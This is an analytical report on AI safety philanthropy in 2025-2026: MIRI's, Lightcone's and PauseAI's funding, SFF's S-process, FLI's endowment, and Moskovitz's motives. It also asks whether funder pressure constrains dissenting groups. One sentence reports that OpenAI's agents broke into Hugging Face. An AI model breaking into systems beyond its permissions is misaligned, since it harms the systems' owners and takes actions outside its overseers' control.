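Other wealthy donors replaced most of the money. Small donors probably mattered most at Lightcone, which also covered about half of its spending with income from its conference venue. At MIRI and PauseAI, a few patrons supplied most of the recent income. The most important patrons over the years have been Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose money comes largely from one gift by Vitalik Buterin.

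### Who supplied the money

MIRI received about $16.3 million between December 2025 and early 2026. The table shows each source's share with and without Moskovitz's gift, calculated from the amounts MIRI published.

| Source | Amount | Share | Share without Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M | 61% | – |
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | $2.9M | 18% | 46% |
| About 350 fundraiser donors | $1.8M | 11% | 29% |
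| SFF | $1.6M | 10% | 25% |
| Total | $16.3M | 100% | 100% |

Moskovitz is one of the two people behind the largest funder, so the last column, which excludes him, better shows whether other donors replaced it. Without his money, MIRI still raised $6.3 million, more than the $4.38 million a year it used to get from Open Philanthropy. But this was its first fundraiser in six years, and one person gave almost half of the $6.3 million.

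The 350 donors had more influence than their 11% share suggests, because SFF's match depended on their gifts. Those gifts and the match together made up 54% of the money that did not come from Moskovitz.

MIRI called these people small donors, but about 50 of them gave around $5,000 or more. MIRI did not publish the amounts, so the split between those 50 and the other 300 is a guess. If the 300 gave an average of $1,000, they contributed $300,000, and the 50 larger donors averaged about $30,000. If the 300 averaged $2,000, they contributed $600,000. Either way, people giving less than $5,000 supplied only about 2% to 4% of the $16.3 million. Most of the "small donor" money probably came from people who were well off but not rich enough to keep an organization open on their own.

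PauseAI relied on one funder almost as heavily. FLI gave 59% of the funding PauseAI had listed by December 2025, and later became a major supporter of PauseAI US. Neither group had depended on Open Philanthropy, so FLI was their first big funder rather than a replacement.

Lightcone spent $6.3 million in 2025. Based on Lightcone's figures, Lighthaven's customers covered roughly 51% of that, the public fundraiser of late 2024 covered about 32%, and SFF, the EA Infrastructure Fund and other sources covered the remaining 17%. Lightcone has not said how many people gave to the fundraiser or how much came from the biggest donors, so the fundraiser's share may include some large gifts.

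Lightcone's two public fundraisers roughly replaced Open Philanthropy's last grants, which averaged $1.48 million a year. Each fundraiser raised far less than the $4.5 million Open Philanthropy gave in 2022, and Lightcone made up the difference mainly by spending less.

### How SFF divides Tallinn's money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which lets a funder delegate decisions to several people without requiring them to agree. Applicants first fill in a form that also requests a "speculation grant", an advance from one of a group of people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. The money usually arrives within a month of approval. Winning a speculation grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the full round, which takes six to eight months. SFF says that more than 95% of the applications its evaluators considered in past rounds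 had received a speculation grant.

The evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, then read the applications. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how valuable another dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. The curve usually falls, since a group's first $100,000 may keep it open while its tenth $100,000 pays for something less important. Evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their curves during the round. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more of his money.

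Software then combines the curves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an SFF evaluator four times, described the basic rule in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026): the participants take turns, and each gives the next portion of money to whichever applicant they value most at that point.

An invented example shows why this differs from a vote. Two evaluators each have $200,000 to give in portions of $100,000. The table shows how many points each evaluator assigns to an applicant's first and second $100,000.

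| Applicant | Evaluator A, first | Evaluator A, second | Evaluator B, first | Evaluator B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest group | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Research lab | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Think tank | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

A goes first and gives $100,000 to the protest group, which A scores at 10. B gives $100,000 to the lab. A's best remaining options are a second $100,000 for the protest group, scored at 8, and a first $100,000 for the think tank, scored at 7, so A funds the protest group again. For the same reason, B gives the lab another $100,000. The think tank gets nothing, although it is the only applicant that both evaluators like.

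Averaging the scores would have changed the result. The think tank would have averaged 7 and 6, and the protest group and the lab 5 and 4 each. The think tank would then have received $200,000 and the other two $100,000 each.

Suppose each evaluator now gets another $100,000 and thinks a third portion for their favorite would be worth only 3 points. A pays for the think tank's first portion, and B sees that it is covered and pays for the second. They split the cost of the applicant they agree on, and neither has to guess whether the other will pay.

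An unpopular campaign can therefore win a lot of money from SFF if one evaluator is very enthusiastic, even if the others think it is worthless. But it may get nothing if that evaluator only moderately approves. If A had given the protest group 5 points instead of 10, A would have spent the original $200,000 on the think tank.

In 2025, SFF added a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's curves, which gave widely liked applicants another chance. Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts and fund applicants that the process did not recommend.

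### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn publishes guidance on what he wants to fund, which puts reducing the risk of human extinction from AI first. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) summarizes the guidance. Liron Shapira, who hosts the AI risk show *Doom Debates*, was an evaluator in SFF's 2026 round.

Tallinn's "restrictive" priorities are limits on AI, including certification for large data centers, speed limits on training runs, liability laws, labels that show when people are dealing with a machine, committees that could veto the release of large models, and global off-switches. His "constructive" priorities are meant for a world where advanced AI may arrive anyway. They include tools that make groups of people smarter, AI for health, safety specifications that humans can read and check, and controls built into chips. As a last resort, he would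 also support work on moral principles that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people well.

The restrictive list is much closer to what the dissenting organizations want than anything in Coefficient's request for governance proposals. MIRI wants governments to build an off-switch, and a speed limit strict enough to stop the largest training runs would amount to a pause. But the constructive list is so broad that a laboratory with no interest in slowing AI can qualify, so pause campaigns must compete with many other kinds of work for Tallinn's money.

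### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute between $10 million and $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. Six of its twelve evaluators worked on a main track. Three worked on a track for freedom, meaning the prevention of concentrated power, and three on a track for fairness, meaning the use of AI to help people who have little power.

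MIRI's $1,607,000 was the third-largest recommendation on the published list, and Lightcone's $1,311,000 was the fifth-largest. Together they made up 8.5% of the round. The largest recommendation went to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

The Freedom Track's three evaluators accounted for 97% of the money recommended for MIRI, while the main track accounted for 95% of Lightcone's. Two of the main track's six evaluators were MIRI's own Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, and SFF's conflict-of-interest rules should have kept them from recommending money for it. The other four recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. They may have been unenthusiastic, or seen that the Freedom Track had already covered what MIRI needed.

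SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct no more than $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million. The track's evaluators could support any eligible applicant, so its theme explains little about its grants. Tallinn's willingness to trust the three evaluators with far more money than planned mattered more to MIRI, which might otherwise have had a much smaller match to offer its donors.

A bigger budget would not have increased MIRI's funding much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also calculated how the same curves would have divided another $15 million. The round would have been 44% larger, but MIRI would have received only 10% more, an increase of $160,000.

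Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US appears in the 2025 list, which covers most of the recommendations, though they may not have applied. Their absence still shows that Tallinn's preference for restrictions does not guarantee money for the groups that demand them most publicly, as PauseAI US had already found in 2024.

For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, twice its original estimate for 2025, and added rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and technologies that let people enhance themselves. It expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November. Moskovitz's $29 million is about 45% of the $64 million that Manifund now expects SFF to distribute, so SFF is much less independent of the largest funder than it was in 2025.

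SFF's evaluators also had little time for each application. According to Mowshowitz, they had to review more than 200, even after a preliminary filter. SFF expects them to spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer, in some rounds several times longer, but still felt short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". Rushed evaluators probably rely more on what they already know about an applicant. That would favor MIRI and Lightcone, which most people in the field have known for years, over a new protest group.

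### The Future of Life Institute's endowment

In 2021, Buterin gave FLI Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the gift at $665.8 million. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), Buterin expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million from selling it. FLI got roughly $500 million and turned toward political advocacy.

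The gap between $665.8 million and $500 million is unsurprising, because selling a large holding usually pushes its price down. The accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are consistent with the lower number. FLI began 2022 with net assets of $537.1 million, lost $150.8 million on investments that year, recorded $372.7 million in grants, and ended the year with $11.6 million.

| Year | Grants to other organizations | Total spending |
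|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $372.7M | $379.0M |
| 2023 | $9.2M | $16.3M |
| 2024 | $7.3M | $17.4M |
| 2025 | $26.7M | $46.2M |

Most of the 2022 grants probably did not go to AI safety groups. InfluenceWatch reports that FLI converted most of Buterin's gift into an endowment, a fund invested to support an organization for many years. FLI covered most of its 2025 spending from an endowment, even though Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show net assets of only $5.1 million at the end of 2024. FLI most likely moved most of the money to a related organization, which now sends some back when FLI needs it. If that organization received the whole $372.7 million and its investments have merely kept their value, it could pay for about eight years of spending at the 2025 rate.

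The Future of Life Institute (FLI) more than tripled its grants in 2025, to $26.7 million, according to its finances page. Manifund's description of that year's FLI grants included only $7.08 million, so it left out most of the money. If all $26.7 million went to AI safety, Coefficient's share of the field's 2025 funding falls to about 69%. FLI gives only a total, so it is unclear how much went to advocacy.

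The known grants to pause groups, €422,961 to PauseAI and $200,000 to PauseAI US, total less than $700,000, which is under 3% of what FLI granted in 2025 alone. FLI also gave a fairly large grant to Encode, which lobbies for AI laws. It spends heavily on its own campaigns, including $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, about nine times the combined planned budgets of PauseAI US and PauseAI UK.

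Together, SFF and FLI could not replace Coefficient, the largest funder, across the whole field. Their 2025 grants totaled about $61 million, 15% of what Coefficient gave. But they can keep a few organizations open, and the dissenting organizations are few and mostly cheap to run.

### Dependence on cryptocurrency and AI prices

Much of this money comes from people who got rich on cryptocurrency, so several sources can shrink together. Buterin's wealth supports FLI, and he has given directly to MIRI and Lightcone. Tallinn made money from cryptocurrency as well as Skype. The donor who completed MIRI's fundraiser was an Ethereum investor, and Jed McCaleb, who helped Lightcone through 2023, is a cryptocurrency entrepreneur.

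MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices were down around the time of its 2025 fundraiser. Excluding money from Moskovitz, the Ethereum investor gave 46% of what MIRI raised then, and Tallinn gave another 25%. MIRI could have lost both donors' support if prices had fallen further.

FLI is less exposed to digital asset prices now than its history suggests, because it sold most of Buterin's gift. It held only about $31,000 in digital assets at the end of 2024, although its accounts don't show what the endowment contains.

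The value of AI companies may now matter more. Shapira called Tallinn one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that both Tallinn and Moskovitz had much of their wealth invested in AI, and asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One respondent thought such a crash was not very unlikely. Another suggested that money might matter less afterward, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. A successful campaign for a halt would also reduce the fortunes that had paid for it, but money might matter less then too. A temporary crash would be worse for the campaigners, because AI investment could recover after they had lost their funding.

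### Pressure from the other patrons

SFF lets its evaluators disagree, but Tallinn's preferences affect the results at several stages. He helps choose the evaluators and some of the people who approve speculation grants, decides how much money each evaluator directs, and can change the final amounts. An organization that wants his money has good reason to read his list of priorities before applying. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether applicants should study the projects that usually get funding or whether that would be gaming the system. An applicant that changes its plans after studying those projects is responding to funder pressure, as it would be if it did the same for any other funder.

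SFF's terms also put some pressure on grantees, who by default must release any intellectual property they produce for anyone to use, with exceptions for work that publication would undermine. This requirement hardly affects a protest group, but it would have fit badly with MIRI's 2018 decision to keep much of its research private. Groups must also apply again for each new grant, often to different evaluators and with no guarantee of success, so SFF's money is harder to plan around than the two- and three-year grants MIRI once had from Open Philanthropy.

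Matching terms affect how a group spends its time. Matching pledges made up 28% of the money SFF recommended in 2025, and the software gave a boost to applicants who accepted them. SFF wanted the pledges to attract other donors and make its grantees less dependent on it. Grantees chose their own deadline and matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar they raised. MIRI chose a one-to-one match with a December 31 deadline, which helps explain why it received almost a third of its donations on that day. Matching rewards groups that already have supporters who can give, and is less useful to a new group that needs money to find them.

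FLI's grantees can depend on it even though FLI is independent of its own donors. FLI accepts no money from large technology companies, companies trying to build human-level AI, or governments, and it says Buterin has no role in its decisions. Its staff develop its policy positions, and its five directors check that they fit its mission. One of the directors is Tallinn, who has also donated to FLI. He has only one vote, but FLI and Tallinn are the two main alternatives to the largest funder, and his seat on the board means they are not fully separate. A group that lost his confidence might find it harder to get money from either.

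So far these patrons have mostly funded groups that already shared their views. PauseAI and MIRI already believed that AI development should slow down, so any pressure from their funders is hard to see. It would be easier to see if a group took FLI's money to campaign for a pause, decided that a pause was a mistake, and then asked for a renewal. If FLI dropped either PauseAI group, that group would have to replace about half of its income, while FLI's own budget would change little.

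## Why did Dustin Moskovitz give to dissenting groups in 2026?

Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, but MIRI's announcement didn't give his reasons or mention any conditions. His other gifts that year suggest he wanted people outside Coefficient Giving to help choose where his money went. There is much less evidence that he had come to support a halt to AI development.

The table shows his known gifts and offers outside Coefficient in 2026. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes from Manifund's tally.

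| Recipient | Amount | Who chooses the final grantees |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $10M | Moskovitz, who gave directly |
| SFF's main round | $29M | SFF's evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | About $5M | Moskovitz, or evaluators he decides to follow |

These are small sums for him. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife giving away their $20 billion fortune* (Coacci, 2025) reports that he and Cari Tuna gave away more than $600 million in 2025. The MIRI gift is less than 2% of that, and all three commitments together are about 7%. A donor who gives this much can afford to support a plan he thinks will probably fail.

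### How Lightcone Commons works

Lightcone Commons is an online platform where donors share applications, research and costs. Oliver Habryka launched it in July 2026 and planned quarterly funding rounds. He expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

The platform uses a version of SFF's S-process, so funders can rank projects themselves or rank evaluators and let the evaluators choose. When several participants want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

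Suppose Moskovitz has $5 million to give, Jaan Tallinn has $10 million, and both want a project to receive $300,000. Moskovitz pays $100,000 and Tallinn pays $200,000. If Tallinn wants the project to receive $450,000, he pays the last $150,000 alone.

Moskovitz could help a campaign without choosing to fund it, because donors who share the cost of one project have more money left for others. If he pays part of the cost of a research lab that Tallinn would otherwise have funded alone, Tallinn has more left for a pause group.

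Funders control their own money and no participant can veto another's grant, so Moskovitz could refuse to fund a particular group but couldn't stop Tallinn from funding it. Before a round closes, each funder sees which grants his money would pay for and can still change his budget or rankings. The others can then adjust theirs, and the round closes only when everyone approves their own final list. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from all later rounds.

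The evaluators confirmed for the first round included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Habryka, and the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Elizabeth Van Nostrand. The others were Caleb Parikh, who ran the Long-Term Future Fund, and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, a large Coefficient grantee. Habryka picks the evaluators, although funders can bring their own. He didn't say in his post which of them Moskovitz planned to follow, so joining the platform wasn't an endorsement of Yudkowsky or Soares.

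Several rules could help campaigning groups. If the funder allows it, the platform can pass money to lobbying organizations and most foreign groups. Applicants don't need the advance grant that SFF normally requires before a full evaluation. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, as Mowshowitz planned to do, so they have more time for the rest. But Lightcone's staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it, and one reader asked whether those ratings would influence where the money went.

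### The first round's money

The funders on Habryka's list had offered at least $24.3 million, including $10 million from Tallinn on the condition that others gave $10 million. Excluding Tallinn and Moskovitz, they had offered about $9.3 million, slightly too little to meet that condition, though two anonymous donors might have given more than their listed minimums. Moskovitz's $5 million may therefore have secured Tallinn's $10 million.

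Moskovitz was also listed for $10 million over the first year if the first round went well. Habryka's post doesn't explain how he would judge whether it had.

Lightcone earns money from the platform. Funders pay an extra 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to Lightcone. Large donors get discounts. Moskovitz's first $5 million would bring Lightcone up to $150,000. At the full rate, four $20 million rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than the $2 million or so that Lightcone needs from donors in a normal year. Running the platform will use up some of that income, but Moskovitz could still help pay for an organization that his foundation ruled out funding in 2024.

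Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations around October 23, 2026. His list of funders, which he called tentative, predates that, so it doesn't show who received grants or whether Moskovitz paid his share. Even if the round closed on time, funders had until late December to send the money.

### Had he changed his mind about AI?

Moskovitz had become much more worried about AI, mostly well before 2026. In October 2025 he told Stratechery that he had once dismissed the risk as "sci-fi". He had assumed developers would keep advanced systems off the internet and shut them down if something went wrong, an idea he now called "so dumb". He had also doubted that models like GPT-2 would ever lead to powerful AI, then reviewed his predictions and found he had been totally wrong. By 2025 he thought the danger was close, and he had stepped down as Asana's chief executive partly to focus on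 it.

Two of his other remarks could support a case for funding MIRI. He blamed much of the danger on "Moloch", a nickname for situations in which competition pushes everyone toward a result nobody wants. If competition prevents companies from slowing down, somebody else has to make them slow down. He also complained that most of Open Philanthropy's efforts on AI regulation had "just gotten nowhere", and a donor who thinks moderate proposals have failed may be more willing to try a radical one.

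Moskovitz didn't draw that conclusion himself. In the same interview, he distanced himself from people who want a pause and mentioned Yudkowsky as someone who makes "a lot of very confident statements". Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* only a few weeks earlier, so if Moskovitz had read it, it hadn't persuaded him by then. He gave to MIRI within about six months of the interview and could have changed his mind about a halt in that time, but nothing in the interview suggests he was about to.

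The incidents that brought recruits to PauseAI can't explain Moskovitz's gift to MIRI either, because they happened later. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, months after MIRI received the money. The break-in probably didn't prompt his offer to Lightcone Commons, which launched the same month, since an offer of that size usually takes time to arrange.

A larger budget is another possible reason, since a donor whose giving grows quickly can back projects he previously ranked too low to fund. He might also support a halt campaign as a hedge, in case he is wrong about its chances.

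### Did he want more independent judgment?

Moskovitz's gifts to SFF and Lightcone Commons are the best evidence that he wanted other people to help direct his money. They make up $34 million of the $44 million in the table, and both let people outside Coefficient decide which projects to support.

They also fit Moskovitz's disagreements with Open Philanthropy's program officers and the hope he expressed in 2024 for more funders. Lightcone Commons builds on the software behind SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and like Lightspeed, it aims to help more donors give money away. Moskovitz was now offering money through a successor to the project that his adviser had refused to support.

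Lightcone launched the platform when it did partly because many new donors may soon arrive. Mowshowitz expects people who get rich from the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to be too busy to investigate charities themselves, and he worries that they will leave the work to cautious foundations that all make the same mistakes. If Lightcone Commons attracts these donors, Moskovitz will have helped create the wider group of funders he wanted.

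Moskovitz's own money doesn't make the field less dependent on him. A reader of Habryka's post thought it would be very strange for a Coefficient grant to count as matching money for his gift through Lightcone Commons, since he is the source of both. The platform gives more people a say in how his money is spent, but the funding itself won't be more diverse until other donors contribute.

Lightcone Commons may also save Moskovitz time. Habryka thinks a funder needs about 10 hours to decide which evaluators to trust and about 50 to choose projects directly. This would appeal to someone who considers his attention scarcer than his money. But in 2024 Moskovitz believed that the public would hold him responsible for whatever an intermediary funded. Lightcone Commons doesn't remove that problem, so he may have become more willing to accept the criticism or thought that checking the final list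 was enough protection.

Habryka recommended that applicants read Moskovitz's most recent essay about his giving, probably "Works in Progress: The Long Journey to Doing Good Better", which appears on Good Ventures' *Speaking & Writing* page. According to the foundation's summary, Moskovitz concludes from 15 years of philanthropy that doing good depends less on finding perfect answers than on accepting uncertainty and being humble. *Our Story*, a letter by Moskovitz and Tuna, likewise describes them as "updating our thinking" and learning from mistakes. People with this attitude have a reason to let others with different views spend some of their money. But the summary and the letter are so general that they would fit almost any grant, and neither mentions MIRI.

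A wish for independent judgment explains the MIRI gift less well, because Moskovitz gave that money directly to one organization. He may have relied on advice from people he trusted, or on SFF's evaluators, who had recommended $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025. He may also have decided for himself that its work was worth $10 million.

### Did Coefficient change course too?

MIRI credited the $10 million to Moskovitz by name, but had credited its earlier grants to Open Philanthropy. He may have wanted to keep the gift separate from Coefficient's work. That separation means Coefficient's staff don't have to defend a campaign they didn't recommend, and grantees who advise governments can more easily say they have nothing to do with it. This would explain why he gave in his own name, but not why he chose MIRI.

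Coefficient itself doesn't appear to have changed its approach to the dissenting organizations. Its largest known AI safety grant, to Resolution, was for technical research. A headline published alongside Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) dates that commitment to July 10, the same month Lightcone Commons launched. Coefficient isn't on Habryka's list of funders for the first round.

Judging from public information, Moskovitz personally became more willing to support dissenting organizations in 2026, while Coefficient continued to fund much the same kinds of work. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Coefficient may have made grants that it hasn't listed.

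### What the gift does to MIRI's independence

Moskovitz became MIRI's largest recent donor only after it had committed to its campaign. He can't easily take the money back, and if he attached no conditions, he has little direct control over how MIRI spends it.

The $10 million will cover about 42% of an $8 million annual budget if MIRI spends it evenly over three years, less than the roughly 60% that Open Philanthropy covered in 2020 and 2021. MIRI also had about two years of reserves before the gift, so it could refuse an unwelcome request from Moskovitz without an immediate crisis.

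The gift also makes MIRI less dependent on its other patrons, so it can cope better if cryptocurrency prices fall or Tallinn loses interest.

Growth is the bigger risk to MIRI's independence. If MIRI used the money to hire more staff and its spending rose to $12 million a year, its $26.3 million in reserves would last about 26 months. It would then have to raise almost twice as much each year as the $6.3 million it got from everyone except Moskovitz in its latest fundraiser, and he would be the obvious person to ask for the difference. If it spent $8 million a year, it would need only $1.7 million more than those other donors gave, which it could probably raise without him.

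Anthropic is the most likely source of conflict, because Moskovitz has ties to the company and a halt would stop its main work. Under pressure, MIRI could keep demanding a halt but, for example, criticize Anthropic less often or avoid publicly disagreeing with Moskovitz. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because an organization can have many reasons for not publishing a criticism.

Lightcone Commons gives Yudkowsky and Soares another reason to care about Moskovitz's opinion of them. They can direct more money to projects they support if funders trust them more as evaluators. They also receive 2% of that money, or $20,000 for each $1 million. The fee is tiny compared with a $10 million gift, but deciding who gets the $1 million may matter to them a good deal. Moskovitz can stop following an evaluator in any later round.

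If he does follow them, they will also influence how he spends his money. Lightcone lets evaluators recommend any organization, apparently including their own employer. A funder who follows Yudkowsky or Soares should therefore check how much of his money would go to MIRI before approving the final list.

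## What does survival show about the strength of funder pressure?

Survival alone shows very little about the strength of funder pressure. Every dissenting organization that stayed open had another major backer. The groups most affected by pressure may have changed their plans or never started, in which case nobody would count them as dissenters. An organization may also have survived because it changed what it did or said to please a funder.

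The table compares the main cases.

| Organization | Reserves at a difficult point | Other main backers | Annual costs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $23.8M at the start of 2023 | Cryptocurrency donors, SFF | $7.7M in 2025 | Changed strategy and expanded its campaign |
| Lightcone | Less than a month's costs in late 2025 | Tallinn and SFF, public donors, venue customers | $6.3M in 2025 | Cut its spending and stayed open |
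| PauseAI | About four months' costs in June 2026 | FLI | At least $300,000 | Active in October 2026, finances unclear |
| PauseAI US | Probably small | FLI, SFF, individual donors | $440,000 | Active, with three employees |
| CAIP | About one month's costs in May 2025 | None committed | At least $1.6M | Laid off most of its staff in June 2025 |

The four survivors all had backers other than the largest funder, while CAIP's donors had mostly stopped giving. But CAIP also had management problems, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of funding and management. Large reserves and low costs weren't necessary for survival, since Lightcone survived with almost no reserves, and both it and MIRI spent far more than CAIP. Only MIRI and Lightcone had ever received the largest funder's money, so the other three cases aren't evidence of what happens when a group loses it.

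There are at least four ways to interpret these cases. Funder pressure may be weak. It may be strong enough to close any group that lacks a windfall or another patron. It may keep dissenters small without closing them. Or it may mainly affect groups that gave in or never started.

### Dissenters lived, and some grew

The case for weak pressure is that dissenting organizations expanded as well as survived. MIRI increased its outreach spending about twentyfold in three years, and PauseAI spread to 17 countries. If the funder that provided most of the field's money was trying to suppress these campaigns, it had little success.

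Habryka's experience is the best evidence that the funder tolerates criticism. In 2024 he publicly told Moskovitz that he was causing great harm to the world. Two years later, Moskovitz offered about $5 million through Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. Manifund reported in November 2026 that the platform expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, but the platform had not yet published results.

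Some of the funder's staff have also encouraged public warnings. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should be encouraged to argue this "loudly and repeatedly". He thought a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He was giving his own opinion, and he also thought that most concrete progress came from years of work behind the scenes. Still, a grantmaker who wanted to silence MIRI would be very unlikely to encourage such warnings.

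Critics have sometimes overestimated how restrictive the funder is. In 2024 Habryka guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient. The funder has since given Redwood more than $70 million. A group with a mistaken belief like this could still censor itself, so a tolerant funder might cause more pressure than it intends.

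But Habryka had already lost his grants when he made his harshest criticisms in that discussion, so he had less to lose than a current grantee. Moskovitz's support for MIRI and Lightcone Commons in 2026 also came too late to explain how either organization survived the previous few years. It shows that he didn't hold a permanent grudge, but not that a group could have counted on his forgiveness.

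### Rescued by other money

Funder pressure looks strong partly because some dissenting organizations barely survived. At its actual rate of spending, MIRI would have run out of money around the end of 2023 without the two cryptocurrency gifts it received in 2021. Those gifts came before MIRI had a campaign to support, and other groups can't plan on similar luck.

There were also few alternative funders, and they sometimes worked together. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) ran one grant round for both Tallinn and FLI, with the same six evaluators. Each funder could still make its own decisions, but an applicant the evaluators disliked risked losing both sources of money.

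Other sources of funding shrank. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but $1.2 million in 2025, before it closed. Its outgoing managers said it closed partly because of institutional difficulties with grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy.

Dissenters also had to compete for independent money with groups that had other reasons to avoid Open Philanthropy. Habryka argued in 2024 that ARC, which researches AI alignment, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had received a very large share of the money available from other funders. Both had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants to limit conflicts of interest. If he was right, a small campaign seeking independent money had to compete with two well-regarded research organizations.

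The patrons who rescued these groups chose organizations they thought were good, so a group that found a patron was probably stronger to begin with. MIRI had known many potential donors for years, and two of its leaders served as evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. An unknown group with the same strategy would have had a harder time even if the largest funder had no opinion about it.

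### How much evidence is one survivor?

A simple calculation shows how much to learn from a survivor. Suppose a dissenting organization has an 80% chance of surviving if funder pressure is weak and a 40% chance if it is strong. These numbers are invented. The rule for updating a belief is:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if pressure is weak ÷ chance of the evidence if pressure is strong)

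If someone thinks weak and strong pressure are equally likely, the odds start at 1 to 1. One survivor doubles them to 2 to 1, because 0.8 divided by 0.4 is 2. Four survivors would raise them to 16 to 1.

A closure shifts the odds toward strong pressure by more than a survival shifts them toward weak pressure. The chance of closing is 20% under weak pressure and 60% under strong pressure, so each closure divides the odds of weak pressure by three. Four survivals and CAIP's closure therefore leave odds of about 5 to 1, or an 84% chance, that pressure is weak.

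That number is too high, partly because the cases aren't independent. FLI supported both PauseAI groups, and SFF supported both MIRI and Lightcone. If each pair counts as a single survivor, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or 57%.

Survivorship bias is a bigger problem because dissenters may become visible only after they find another patron. Suppose there are 100 potential dissenting organizations under strong funder pressure. Half find another patron, and the rest disappear before outsiders notice them. If 80% of those with a patron survive, outsiders see an 80% survival rate, although only 40 of the original 100 survived.

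| | Weak pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Potential dissenters | 100 | 100 |
| Visible to outsiders | 100 | 50 |
| Survivors | 80 | 40 |
| Survivors as a share of all potential dissenters | 80% | 40% |
| Survivors as a share of visible dissenters | 80% | 80% |

Pressure halves the number of survivors in this example, but outsiders see the same 80% survival rate in both worlds. Each visible survivor now multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1, so even a hundred survivors would leave the odds unchanged. CAIP's closure would not change the odds either, because 20% of visible groups close in both worlds.

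The truth is probably less extreme, since outsiders hear about some failures. If they noticed half of the 50 groups that disappeared, they would see 75 dissenters under strong pressure, of which 40, or 53%, survived. Each survivor would then multiply the odds in favor of weak pressure by 1.5. Four independent survivors would bring those odds to about 5 to 1, and one closure would lower them to about 2 to 1.

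This shows that the number of unnoticed failures matters more than whether there are four or five known survivors, but it doesn't show that funder pressure is strong. Someone who was refused a first grant in 2023 and took another job would have left no accounts or closure notice to find.

### Alive but small

Pressure could also limit the size of dissenting organizations without threatening their survival. Lightcone, for example, stayed open partly by spending less. Volunteers can keep a protest group going with very little money, but they can't easily replace lobbyists, lawyers or regional organizers.

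Dissenters can also shrink relative to the field while their budgets grow. MIRI spent 18% more in 2025 than in 2024, while Coefficient's reported commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled. MIRI's spending therefore fell from 3.9% to 2.2% of Coefficient's commitments. An organization that loses influence this way would still count as a survivor.

The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026. By contrast, PauseAI said in June that it had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023.

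| Comparison | Epoch AI's grants from Coefficient | PauseAI's reported spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 grant against about three years of spending | $22.7M | Under $0.6M | At least 38 |
| Grants from February 2023 to March 2026 against spending over roughly the same period | $22.6M | Under $0.6M | At least 38 |
| October 2026 grant against an average year of spending | $22.7M | Under $0.2M | At least 114 |

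The October sum is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient promised Epoch over three years, so it is probably one year's payment. Using PauseAI's listed income of roughly $800,000 instead of its spending would lower the first ratio to about 28, which is still very large.

The organizations do different work, so that gap is not a good measure of pressure. Epoch AI builds datasets and benchmarks that need specialists and computing power. It received $600,000 for computing in July 2026 alone, about as much as PauseAI said it had spent in three years. Epoch AI also doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it takes no position on whether AI progress is good. A funder could prefer this kind of work without wanting to punish anyone who campaigns for a pause.

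Coefficient may also have judged that Epoch was better at its work than PauseAI was. Coefficient's first listed grant to Epoch was $1.96 million in June 2022, so it had watched the organization for four years before committing the largest sum. PauseAI had a shorter record and has had trouble showing what effect its campaigns have.

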